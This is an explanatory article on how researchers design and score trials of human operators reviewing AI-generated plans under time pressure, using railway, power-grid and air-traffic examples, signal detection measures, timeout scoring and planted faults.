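# Operator performance under time pressure when reviewing AI-generated plans: trial designs, measures and what the results can establish

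## What reviewing a machine's plan against the clock involves

In railways, air traffic management, power grids, vehicle fleets and military command, software can draw up a plan that a person must then judge before a deadline. A plan is a proposed set of actions with times and resources attached, such as which train enters which track at what minute, or which power plant reduces its output and when. A plan that mainly sets out timing is a schedule. The operator is the person with authority to approve, change or reject the plan. Organisations use operators to catch faulty plans before they do harm. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were asking how well people review plans under time pressure long before the current generation of AI.

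The time available to operators depends on the setting. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, worked through scenarios with organisations that run European railways, grids and airspace. A railway dispatcher has minutes to reschedule trains after an accident or a technical failure, but may have up to a few hours when there is a temporary obstruction. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace, an hour or two ahead if they foresee the need and within minutes if they don't. Grid engineers have to relieve an overloaded line before it gets hot enough to disconnect automatically.

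Some planning involves almost no time pressure. Air traffic flow planning can begin seven days before the flights, which leaves people ample time to review automated recommendations, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). The adoption of AI tools also varies between control rooms. The same paper describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. Mussi and colleagues (2025) found that airspace supervisors were still dividing up sectors without an integrated support tool.

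### Three trains on a single track

A small invented case shows what the operator has to do. Three trains, A, B and C, are waiting on separate tracks to enter a single-track section. Each needs four minutes to pass through, and the rules allow only one train in the section at a time. The dispatching software proposes to admit A at 10:00, B at 10:04 and C at 10:07. A leaves as B enters, which is fine. But B does not leave until 10:08, so for one minute B and C occupy the section together. The plan has a feasibility fault: it breaks a stated constraint. (On a real railway the interlocking, the signalling equipment that blocks a route already in use, would normally hold C at a red signal, so the likely cost is delay and not a collision.)

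A different plan admits A at 10:00 p.m., B at 10:04 and C at 10:08. No two trains overlap, and C clears the section at 10:12. But C is carrying passengers for the last connecting train of the day, which leaves from the far end of the section at 10:10, so they miss it. This plan has a goal fault, meaning that it satisfies every stated constraint but does not serve what the operator is trying to achieve.

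The operator can approve, change or reject either plan. Approving takes a single action, but changing takes more work. With the overlapping plan, the operator can move C back a minute to 10:08. With the missed-connection plan, the operator can swap B and C, so that C enters at 10:04, leaves at 10:08 and gives its passengers two minutes to change. Either edit produces a new plan that needs its own check, because B may also be due somewhere at a set time. Mussi and colleagues note that on densely used networks a local rescheduling decision can affect the whole traffic flow and have later effects.

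Rejecting the plan leaves three trains standing at a signal, even though it looks like the cautious choice. The operator still has to find another plan by asking the software for one, working one out by hand, or falling back on the previous timetable.

A fourth outcome is that time runs out before the operator responds. The operator may have been halfway through a careful check, on the telephone about something else, or unaware that the plan was on the screen. These cases look the same in a log that records only a missing response.

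### What happens when nobody answers

The consequences of a timeout depend on who has to act for the plan to go ahead. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the operator approves. In an early cockpit example, the Airbus A320's flight computer would not start a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the operator stops it in time.

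While the operator is paying attention, the two arrangements can look much alike, since the same screen shows the same plan and the operator can block it in both. They differ when the deadline passes without an answer. Suppose the three-train plan needs an answer by 9:59 and none comes. Under consent all three trains stay where they are, while under exception A sets off at 10:00 and the rest of the plan follows, including any fault in it. Exception gives the better result if the plan was sound, and consent usually does if it was faulty, though not always, because doing nothing can also be unsafe. For example, a grid engineer who lets a good plan lapse while a line overheats may lose the line.

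*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's well-known ten-step scale, which runs from a machine that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores its supervisor. At step five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At step six, it carries out the suggestion unless the supervisor vetoes it within a limited time. A supervisor who does not respond therefore blocks the plan at step five but allows it at step six. At step seven, the machine acts and informs the supervisor afterwards, when it is too late to review the plan. Dekker and Woods complain that the scale does not explain how a person should decide when to step in, which is most of the difficulty in reviewing a plan under a deadline.

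The phrase "management by exception" also has an older meaning, which can cause confusion. Dekker and Woods trace it to writers on factory management, among them Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that managers should receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked anything unusual. In the mid-1970s, engineers applied the idea to human-machine systems, with a computer in the assistant's place. An operator who works this way may look at a plan only when the computer flags it. This gives some protection against the overlapping plan if the computer has the right running times, but none against the missed connection, because nothing in the software marks that plan as unusual.

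An operator with a veto also has to decide how long to keep reviewing the plan. More evidence improves the judgement, but waiting can make intervention harder or impossible. In the train example, the operator can still put the trains in any order at 9:58. Once B has entered at 10:04, C can no longer make the connection, even if the operator has become certain that it should.

Requiring consent avoids that problem because nothing happens until someone approves the plan. But a person can approve it reflexively, which satisfies the rule without adding a check. In 2001, experimenters tested how far time pressure undermines pilots' informed consent.

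### Three different things to check

"Is this plan all right?" can mean at least three things, and they make very different demands.

Checking the stated constraints is the most mechanical part of the review. For the single-track section, the operator compares each train's entry time with the next one's and looks for a gap of less than four minutes. This takes two comparisons for three trains and nine for ten. The plan and the rulebook contain everything the operator needs, as long as the figures are right. If a speed restriction means B will take five minutes tonight, the plan that admits C at 10:08 also has a feasibility fault, which only someone who has heard about the restriction will see.

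Judging whether a better plan exists means comparing the proposal with plans that are not on the screen. Three trains can go in only six orders, but ten can go in 3,628,800, which is too many to review one by one, so operators need shortcuts. Sometimes a simple calculation is enough. Three trains at four minutes each need twelve minutes of track time, so no plan can clear the section before 10:12. An operator who knows this can see that a plan with entries at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10 is feasible but wastes two minutes. The twelve-minute bound does not help if the aim is to minimise total passenger delay. The operator then has to know how many people are on each train and try some alternatives, or trust the software's search.

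To judge whether the plan serves the right goal, the operator needs knowledge that may not be in the system, such as who is on train C, when the connection leaves and whether its driver would wait two minutes. Finding out may take a telephone call, and the operator cannot control how long that lasts. Mussi and colleagues say that one contribution people can make in railway control is to judge the AI's rescheduling options against operational priorities, or against context that nobody has built into the software.

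Such a fault can arise without any malfunction. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how the Boeing 757's flight management computer deleted the stored altitude restrictions for the descent when a pilot selected a different landing runway. Its designers had assumed that a new runway usually meant landing from the opposite direction, which would require a new descent profile. But if the pilot was only sidestepping to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expected the aircraft to meet the old restrictions. The computer could not detect which change the pilot intended and had no way to prompt the pilot for that information.

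Whether a fault counts as a feasibility fault or a goal fault depends on which constraints people have written down. Once someone enters "C must be out by 10:10" as a constraint, the missed connection becomes a feasibility fault, and the software can rule it out (four of the six orders satisfy the new rule). Designers can convert many goal faults in this way, but only the ones they have thought of. An operator can therefore check the gaps between trains, perhaps flawlessly, find them correct, and still approve the plan that misses the connection.

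### Time pressure as a relation

A deadline of one minute is generous for some reviews and hopeless for others. Time pressure is therefore best defined as a relation: it exists when the time available for review is close to, or below, the time a proper check needs. One can write it as a ratio,

time pressure = time required ÷ time available,

where a value above 1 means that the operator cannot finish. *Operator work load*, a paper on people using a large interactive computer system, applied this ratio to each subtask as a measure of workload.

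An operator has to finish reviewing a plan some time before the deadline, because the planned action takes time to carry out. Mussi and colleagues use the term Last Time To Decide for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect in time. It is the deadline minus the action's lead time. If train A is due to enter at 10:00 and setting its route takes a minute, the last time to decide is 9:59. An operator who receives a plan at 9:56 then has three minutes to review it, or one minute if another incident takes up the other two.

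The actions also have different deadlines. The operator can wait until 10:06, a minute before C is due to enter, to hold C back and fix the overlap, but only until 10:03 to swap B and C and save the connection. An operator who can approve A's movement alone and leave the rest undecided gains four minutes for the harder question. A display with a single button for the whole plan would not allow this.

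The time required is harder to determine because it depends on the person, the size of the plan and the check being made. Suppose a practised dispatcher needs 20 seconds to compare the entry times (the constraint check) and two minutes to find out about connections (the goal check). With one minute left, the ratio of time required to time available is one third for the constraint check and 2 for the goal check, so the dispatcher can do the first without time pressure but cannot finish the second.

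People also differ in speed, so some experimenters set a separate limit for each person. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, trained people to identify the state of a system from a display, then gave them 100, 50 or 25 per cent of their own mean time (ratios of 1, 2 and 4). Even the 100 per cent limit adds a little time pressure, because it cuts off attempts slower than the mean.

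### Following the machine too readily, or not enough

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the available evidence. In the train example, the operator could read the connection times on a second screen but approves the plan because the software proposed it. Complacency is insufficient checking of a system that is usually right. In the same example, the operator has approved two hundred sound plans this week and no longer opens the second screen. The two overlap a good deal. If they differ, it is because automation bias concerns how much weight an operator gives to the advice, while complacency concerns how hard the operator looks. An observer may be unable to distinguish either one from an honest guess by someone who ran out of time, since all three can end in the approval of a faulty plan.

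Calling checking "insufficient" also requires a standard. Suppose one plan in a hundred is faulty, and a check adds a minute of delay and detects 80% of faults. If a missed fault causes 50 minutes of delay, checking saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.4 minutes per plan, less than the minute it takes. It is then sensible for an operator to approve plans without checking them. If a missed fault causes 500 minutes of delay, checking saves an average of four minutes per plan, and skipping it is hard to defend. A low rate of checking therefore doesn't show complacency unless we also know how often the system fails and how serious a failure is.

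The opposite error is to refuse good advice. An operator who distrusts the software might reject a sound plan with entries at 10:00, 10:04 and 10:08 and replace it with their own, which clears the section two minutes later. Operators can distrust software because its reasoning is hidden, or because it is visible but differs from their own. Olson argues that pilots who cannot adequately assess what the automation is doing will probably either accept it blindly or intervene when it was right.

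If so, pushing operators towards more trust or more suspicion only replaces one error with the other, and the remedy has to help them judge the plans. GridOptions attempts this by presenting a range of possible actions with the evidence for and against each, where a conventional tool would offer one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this draws on the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. It also gives the operator more to read before the deadline.

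## How review decisions are scored

To score a review, experimenters have to know which plans were sound, so they usually put errors, called planted faults, into some of the plans. If the operator can only accept or reject a plan, each decision has one of four outcomes: a sound plan is accepted, a sound plan is rejected, a faulty plan is accepted, or a faulty plan is rejected.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
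|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection |
| Faulty plan | Wrong acceptance | Correct rejection |

Two rates describe the whole table. The correct acceptance rate is the share of sound plans that the operator accepts, and the wrong acceptance rate is the share of faulty plans that the operator accepts. Many studies call these the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, terms from perception experiments. Other researchers, including Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the fault as the thing to detect, so that a "hit" is a fault caught. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check which convention each one uses.

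In an invented example, an operator reviews 200 plans, 50 of them faulty, with ample time, and then reviews a similar set of 200 under a short time limit.

| | Ample time | Short limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted (of 150) | 135 (90%) | 126 (84%) |
| Faulty plans rejected (of 50) | 30 (60%) | 22 (44%) |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 74% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 0.84 |
| Bias, c | −0.51 | −0.57 |

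Someone who accepted all 200 plans without reading them would stop no faulty plans but still score 75%, one point more than the hurried operator, who stopped 22. Accuracy also depends on how many faulty plans the experimenters include. If only 10 of the 200 were faulty, and the hurried operator accepted sound plans and stopped faulty ones at the same rates as before, the operator would score 82%, while accepting everything would score 95%.

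### Sensitivity and bias

The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of thing and how readily they say yes. The theory assumes that each plan gives the operator an impression of soundness, which can be pictured as a number. Sound plans produce higher numbers on average, but the numbers for sound and faulty plans overlap because some faulty plans look fine and some sound ones look odd. The operator accepts a plan if its number exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Wrong acceptances can therefore rise because the numbers overlap more or because the operator has lowered the criterion.

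Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. In the terms used here they are:

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(wrong acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(wrong acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

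With ample time, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(40%) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.53 and c is −0.51. Under the short limit, z(84%) is 0.99 and z(56%) is 0.15, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −0.57. A d′ of 0 means that the operator cannot tell sound plans from faulty ones at all. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. (For a researcher who treats faults as the signal, d′ stays the same and c changes sign.)

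In this example, time pressure cut sensitivity by almost half but hardly changed bias, which affects the choice of remedy. Suppose a manager tells the hurried operator to be more suspicious, and the operator raises the threshold until 60% of faulty plans are rejected again. With d′ still at 0.84, the operator would also reject about 42 of the 150 sound plans, compared with 15 when there was ample time. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the reverse case in factories, where quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their bias changes. Remedies for a change in bias would not work if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined instead.

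Bias can also change when accuracy does not. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, others got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and a control group had no help. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. However, c was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation than in the control group, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation, so those participants needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Because a "yes" meant that the theme was present, not that the AI was right, the shift does not directly measure a tendency to agree with the AI.

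Both d′ and c depend on which cases are counted. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, counting only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when the AI was correct and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicates a leaning against the advice. Such disagreements made up only about a third of all cases. The same rates cannot be calculated for operators who see the AI's plan straight away, because they never give a first answer. A positive c from studies that collect a first answer therefore does not contradict a negative c from studies that do not.

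The formulas also assume that the impressions from sound plans and from faulty plans follow bell curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ changes with the operator's bias even when the overlap stays the same. Researchers cannot test this assumption with accept-or-reject answers. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that a test needs graded answers, such as ratings from "certainly sound" to "certainly faulty", so that researchers can calculate the two rates at several thresholds.

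The assumption of equal width is doubtful for plans because faults vary so much. Suppose the 50 faulty plans in the example contain 25 feasibility faults, of which the unhurried operator catches 22, and 25 goal faults, of which the operator catches 8. The combined result is still 30 out of 50, with a d′ of 1.53, but that figure doesn't describe performance on either type of fault. Calculated separately against the same sound plans, d′ is 2.46 for feasibility faults and 0.81 for goal faults.

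d′ cannot be calculated directly for someone who makes no errors or gives every plan the same verdict, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each count of acceptances and one to each total before working out the rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study in which people guessed whether their teammates were human, used this correction. For the person who accepts all 200 plans, it gives acceptance rates of 150.5/151 for sound plans and 50.5/51 for faulty ones, and hence a d′ of 0.38, although that person has distinguished nothing. The result is above 0 only because the set contains more sound plans than faulty ones. Stanislaw and Todorov note that when both rates are 100%, most researchers take d′ to be 0.

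### Plans that the operator changes

Real operators can edit a plan, but edits do not fit into the table. The example from the previous section, in which three trains each need the single track to themselves for four minutes, shows why.

| Proposed entry times | Operator's version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 10:00, B 10:04, C 10:07 | C moves to 10:08 | Fault repaired |
| A 10:00, B 10:04, C 10:07 | B and C swap places | Fault left in: C and B now overlap |
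| A 10:00, B 10:04, C 10:07 | B moves to 10:03 | New fault: B no longer meets C but overlaps A |
| A 10:00, B 10:04, C 10:08 | B moves to 10:05, C to 10:10 | Sound plan made worse by two minutes |

If the experimenters count every edit of a faulty plan as a correct rejection, the first three rows all score as successes. If they count only repaired plans, an operator who spotted the overlap but bungled the repair scores the same as one who noticed nothing. Two scores work better, one for whether the operator detected the fault and one for the state of the final plan. Suppose an operator edits 30 of 50 faulty plans, repairing 18, leaving the fault in 5 and introducing a new fault in 7. The operator may have detected up to 30 faults, but only 18 plans ended up sound.

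Scoring detection requires some evidence of what the operator was trying to do. An operator who swaps B and C might have tried and failed to remove the overlap, or might never have seen it and been trying to save C's connection. Experimenters can ask the operator to mark the fault before editing, but this takes time and may prompt a search the operator would not otherwise have made.

Edits to sound plans also need to be scored. Otherwise, an operator who rearranges everything will look diligent. *SkillLens* (2026), a study in which people revised an AI agent's skills, looked at whether participants checked for both improvements and regressions before keeping a revision, and whether they had evidence from cases other than the one that prompted it. The equivalent for a dispatcher is checking how moving train C affects the trains behind it.

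### Plans with no single right answer

When a planted fault makes a plan break a rule, the correct answer is clear. But many plans are only better or worse than others, and people may reasonably disagree about which are better. Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Scoring goal faults requires a similar choice, since the missed connection counts as an error only if someone has decided that those passengers matter more than the delay to train B.

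One approach is to have a panel of experts judge each plan independently, without a deadline and without knowing what the operator decided. Panel members who know how events turned out tend to judge the decision by its result. The experimenters should report how often the panel members agreed. If five dispatchers split three to two over a plan, marking an operator wrong for siding with the two adds noise to the score, so such plans are better left out of the accept-or-reject table and reported separately. Panels are slow, and some researchers combine them with automated scoring. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) does this for management decisions without a verifiable right answer, using criteria that include whether a decision satisfies several constraints at once and how coherent the reasons for it are.

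Experimenters can also run the chosen plan through a simulator and measure the delay, fuel use or power lost. A bad decision can turn out well in a single run, so they need many runs with varied disturbances, and they need to run the rejected plan as well for comparison. The score reflects only what the simulator includes, so a missed connection doesn't affect the score if the simulator has trains but no passengers.

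If there is an agreed measure of value, researchers can calculate how much worse a decision was than the best available choice, a loss often called regret. *Late but Valuable* (2026), which tests AI models as decision-makers in simulated laboratory tasks, defines regret as the value of the best action minus the value of the chosen action, averaged over all cases. For large schedules, researchers may not know the best plan, so they compare the operator's plan with the best known one, perhaps found by a solver that ran overnight. If the operator's plan causes 130 passenger-minutes of delay and the best known plan causes 100, the measured loss is 30 passenger-minutes. The true loss may be higher, because a better plan may exist that nobody has found. The measured loss also reflects both the operator's mistakes and the effect of having only two minutes to decide.

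### Answers that come late or not at all

How a study scores timeouts can affect its result more than the variable it tests. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave participants 25 seconds to accept or refuse a machine's choice of vehicle for a mission, and recorded an incorrect response if they didn't answer in time. This rule is simple and strict, but it gives a missed deadline the same score as a wrong answer.

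The hurried operator made 52 errors in 200 plans. If 20 of these were really timeouts that the experimenters had counted as errors, 12 on sound plans and 8 on faulty ones, the same log would support four different sets of figures.

| Scoring of a timeout | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an error | 74% | 0.84 | −0.57 |
| As a rejection | 78% | 1.25 | −0.37 |
| As an acceptance | 80% | 1.25 | −0.78 |
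| Left out | 82% | 1.42 | −0.65 |

Excluding timeouts makes the short time limit look almost harmless, because accuracy is then close to the 82.5% measured with ample time. But the operator is likely to run out of time on the hardest plans, so this method removes the cases in which the deadline reduced accuracy most.

Scoring a timeout as a rejection matches management by consent, and scoring it as an acceptance matches management by exception. In the matching system, each rule correctly counts the faulty plans that the operator and the timeout rule together would have let through. But scoring timeouts as rejections also credits the operator with stopping 8 faulty plans that were stopped only because time ran out. It is safest to report the number of timeouts for sound and faulty plans separately, so that readers can apply whichever rule fits the system they have in mind. Answers of "not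 sure" should also be reported separately, as they were in the study of people guessing whether teammates were human.

A score should pair each answer's value with its own arrival time. *Late but Valuable* compares this calculation with a shortcut that multiplies the average quality of all answers by the share that arrive on time. The results can differ a lot because the shortcut's average includes answers that arrived too late to use. Suppose 60 of 100 answers arrive on time and are worth 0.5 points each on average, while the 40 late ones, which came from more careful checks, would have been worth 0.9. If late answers earn nothing, the true value is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30 points per answer. The shortcut multiplies the overall average of 0.66 by 0.6, which gives about 0.40.

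### Decision time

Decision time runs from when the plan appears to when the operator answers. An average alone can mislead because a deadline cuts off the slow cases. Suppose five reviews would take 20, 30, 40, 70 and 90 seconds, an average of 50. With a limit of 60 seconds, only the three shortest finish, and their average is 30 even though the operator worked no faster. *SkillLens* excludes unfinished tasks from its time summaries, and Tatasciore and colleagues based their decision times on correct decisions only. Both choices are reasonable if the number of excluded cases appears next to the average. A fuller method is to report the share of reviews complete after 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on, with unfinished reviews kept in the total.

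The spread of review times matters because finishing one review early doesn't make up for finishing another late. An operator who takes between 35 and 45 seconds per plan, averaging 40, always meets a one-minute limit. An operator who takes 10 seconds for half the plans and 70 for the rest also averages 40 seconds, but misses the limit on half of them.

People can also trade speed for accuracy. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants given a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, and those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5. The groups were similarly accurate, so the recommendation looks more efficient, but the average times do not show how accurate either group would have been with a 30-second limit. To find out, experimenters have to set several time limits and measure sensitivity (d′) at each. A display that gives a higher d′ at every limit is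 better, but if each display does better at some limits, the choice depends on how long operators will have in practice.

### Weighting errors by severity

Every wrong acceptance counts equally in the decision table, whatever delay it would cause. Suppose 40 of the 50 faulty plans contain minor faults that would each cause 5 minutes of delay, 10 contain serious faults that would each cause 100, and each wrong rejection of a sound plan adds 2 minutes. Two operators who each wrongly accept 20 faulty plans and wrongly reject 15 sound ones have identical accuracy, d′ and c. But if one misses only minor faults, the total delay is 130 minutes, while if the other misses 12 minor faults and 8 serious ones, it is 890.

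A severity-weighted loss comes closer to measuring what an organisation cares about, but a few cases can dominate it. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) reports an example from tests in which AI planning agents obtained information from a simulated operator. When the researchers switched to a simulated operator that better matched human reply patterns, more of the final plans were optimal, but the average loss rose. The loss measure penalised infeasible plans heavily, so a few of them could outweigh improvements elsewhere. Experimenters should therefore fix the weights before they see the results and also publish the unweighted counts.

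Severity also determines how much an operator ought to lean towards acceptance. Under the standard assumptions, the value of c that minimises expected loss is

best c = ln[(share of faulty plans × cost of a wrong acceptance) ÷ (share of sound plans × cost of a wrong rejection)] ÷ d′.

If both errors are equally harmful, the hurried operator with a d′ of 0.84 does best at a c of about −1.30, accepting 96% of sound plans and 81% of faulty ones, for an accuracy of about 77%. An experimenter who pays participants for accuracy therefore rewards them for accepting most faulty plans. If a wrong acceptance is three times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the best c is 0, and if it is ten times as harmful, the operator should lean strongly towards rejection. A negative c therefore does not by itself prove automation bias, because the interpretation also depends on how harmful each error is and whether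 the operator knew this.

### Evidence of checking

An operator can correctly accept a plan without checking it, and when three in four plans are sound, one who accepts every plan unchecked will usually be right. Researchers therefore also record what the operator did before answering: which windows they opened and in what order, whether they telephoned anyone, and, with an eye tracker, where they looked and for how long.

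These records help to explain decisions that look the same in the decision table. Suppose an operator approves the plan that misses the connection. If the log shows that the timetable stayed closed and 40 seconds remained, the operator chose not to look. If the timetable was open when time ran out, the deadline is the more likely explanation. If the operator read the right line with time to spare and still approved the plan, they may have misunderstood the line or trusted the software over what they had read.

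Records of what operators checked don't reliably show what information they used. People can look at a number without taking it in, and an experienced dispatcher may know from memory when the last connection leaves. These records are most useful when the experimenters have worked out beforehand which piece of information reveals each planted fault, and can compare operators who consulted it with those who did not.

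### Workload, awareness, trust and agreement

Workload questionnaires record how demanding the task felt. In the widely used NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They usually complete it at the end of a session, so their ratings can miss short peaks in workload. Tatasciore and colleagues instead asked participants to rate their workload from 1 to 10 after every mission, with five seconds to answer. A low rating may mean that the display makes checking easy or that the operator has stopped checking.

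Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Experimenters often measure it by stopping the simulation, hiding the screen and asking questions such as "Which train will leave the section first?" The answers show whether the operator had the knowledge needed to judge a plan, but not whether they used it. The questions can also teach people what to look at in the next trial. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and treated the three outcomes in the title separately, because extra information about a machine's reasoning might increase the operator's workload or reduce it by making the machine easier to assess.

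*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared trust ratings, which record an attitude, with behaviour. Seventeen US Army aviators handled four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Neither their general readiness to trust technology nor their trust rating after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, and the tasks did not involve reviewing plans. Higher workload was associated with following the system's prompts to switch the automation on, which is a reason to measure workload alongside decisions.

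A trust rating would not measure correct review even if it predicted behaviour perfectly, because more trust is an improvement only when the plan is sound. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, average trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale when participants saw more of the machine's reasoning, but the share of wrong recommendations they rejected stayed almost the same, at 72% and 73%. Satisfaction and usability scores have the same limitation. Operators may like a display because it makes approval quick, and those who wrongly accept a plan usually don't know it when they answer the questionnaire.

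Agreement rates don't separate correct acceptances from wrong ones, although they look more objective and a working system can collect them without knowing which plans were faulty. The operator in the 200-plan example agreed with the machine 155 times with ample time and 154 times under the short limit, even though wrong acceptances rose from 20 to 28, because correct acceptances fell by 9. Comparing the agreement rate with the share of plans that deserve acceptance doesn't solve this. An operator who approved three plans in four at random would match that share of 75% and let through 37 or 38 of the 50 faulty plans.

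## How a trial is built: time limits, planted faults and comparison groups

The hurried operator in the 200-plan example stopped 22 of 50 faulty plans. What a railway could learn from that figure depends on how much time the experimenters allowed, which faults they planted and how often, and whose performance they used for comparison. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that no standard protocol for testing AI assistants existed yet. AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic control, has since drawn up one with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a European Commission summary of the project's work up to September 2025. The project also has software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, and procedures for assessing workload and trust.

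### Deriving the time limit from the job

A time limit should match the time that operators would have at work. For a single plan, it runs from when the operator can start reading to the last moment when a decision would leave enough time for the action to work. This lead time varies, because switching power lines is quick but starting a power station can take hours. Marot and colleagues give an example from a power grid. At 7:00 an operator sees forecasts of two possible incidents, at about 8:30 in one area and about 9:00 in another. Only one action could prevent the 8:30 incident, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to take it. An experimenter who set the limit by the time of the incident would allow 90 minutes for a two-minute decision. For the 9:00 incident, the operator can wait for a new simulation at 8:00, which may show that the problem has gone away.

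This calculation treats each plan as if it were the only one, but plans also have to wait for each other. Suppose 20 plans arrive per hour at random moments, and one operator reviews them in order. Reviews average two minutes and follow an exponential distribution, which means many short ones and a few long ones. The operator could finish 30 plans an hour, so is busy two-thirds of the time. The standard result for this kind of queue is

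mean time from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.1 hours, or six minutes.

A plan takes six minutes on average, four of which are spent waiting for the operator. The share of plans that take longer than t minutes is e^(−t/6), so about 43% take over five minutes. If the operator were always free when a plan arrived, only 8% would take that long.

Suppose each plan needs an answer within five minutes of arriving, and the operator reviews plans even when they are late. The time left when a review starts then varies a great deal.

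| Time left when the review starts | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| The full five minutes | 33% |
| Two to five minutes | 26% |
| Less than two minutes | 11% |
| None: the deadline has passed | 29% |

A trial that gives participants five minutes for every plan therefore reproduces the conditions of only a third of the plans. Drawing each plan's limit from this distribution would be more realistic. The result also depends on how busy the operator is. At 25 plans per hour, the mean time doubles to 12 minutes and 66% of plans take over five minutes, so experimenters should use the arrival rate of a busy hour rather than a daily average.

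Real queues depart from the formula because one accident can trigger a dozen new plans at once, and operators may pick out urgent plans first or read faster when the list grows. If an organisation records when plans arrive and when operators open them, those records are a better basis for the time limits.

Of the several ways to impose time pressure, a fixed deadline for each plan is the easiest to analyse, because every participant has the same time for the same plan. But a fixed deadline doesn't guarantee pressure. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants had 60 seconds to accept or reject a machine's choice of vehicle for a mission. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with a more detailed display and 18.0 with a less detailed one, both under a third of the limit. Experimenters can instead base the limits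 on people's own unhurried times, as Coury and Boulette did.

A backlog lets participants work at their own pace, but each extra minute on one plan delays the rest. This tests whether they spend their time on the right plans, which a fixed deadline can't do. However, it makes the link between time and accuracy hard to interpret. If people spend longer on difficult plans and still get more of them wrong, longer reviews will appear to cause errors.

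Other duties can also limit the time an operator has for review. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave students a simulated air traffic sector containing a median of eight aircraft. The students accepted aircraft into the sector and handed them off as they left, while also watching for conflicts (pairs on course to pass too close together) that the automation had missed. The time they had for each conflict depended on the rest of the traffic. This design resembles a control room more closely, but the experimenter needs detailed records to know how much time each conflict received.

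Such duties can have a large effect on a queue. If telephone calls take up a quarter of the operator's time in the earlier example, capacity falls from 30 plans an hour to 22.5. Modelled as a uniform slowdown, the calls raise the mean time from arrival to decision from six minutes to 24. Leaving them out of a trial therefore removes most of the time pressure.

### Choosing what goes wrong

A planted fault should have a cause that could occur in the real system. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), software advised participants which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The advice was wrong on 20% of missions because the software had left out a factor such as rain on the route, miscalculated the size of a factor's effect, or both. Participants could find each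 mistake by comparing the advice with a map. A railway trial could similarly give the planning software an out-of-date running time and use the faulty plan that results.

Some plans should also contain harmless errors. Otherwise, participants can learn to reject a plan as soon as anything looks odd, without working out whether it matters. Tatasciore and colleagues put an error into 10% of the missions on which the advice was correct, but made it too small to change which vehicle was better. For a similar reason, Griffiths and colleagues included 18 near-misses, in which the aircraft came close together but stayed legally separated, alongside 30 real conflicts. In the train example, the display could list train A as having eight carriages when it has six, which would be harmless if all the platforms were long enough for eight.

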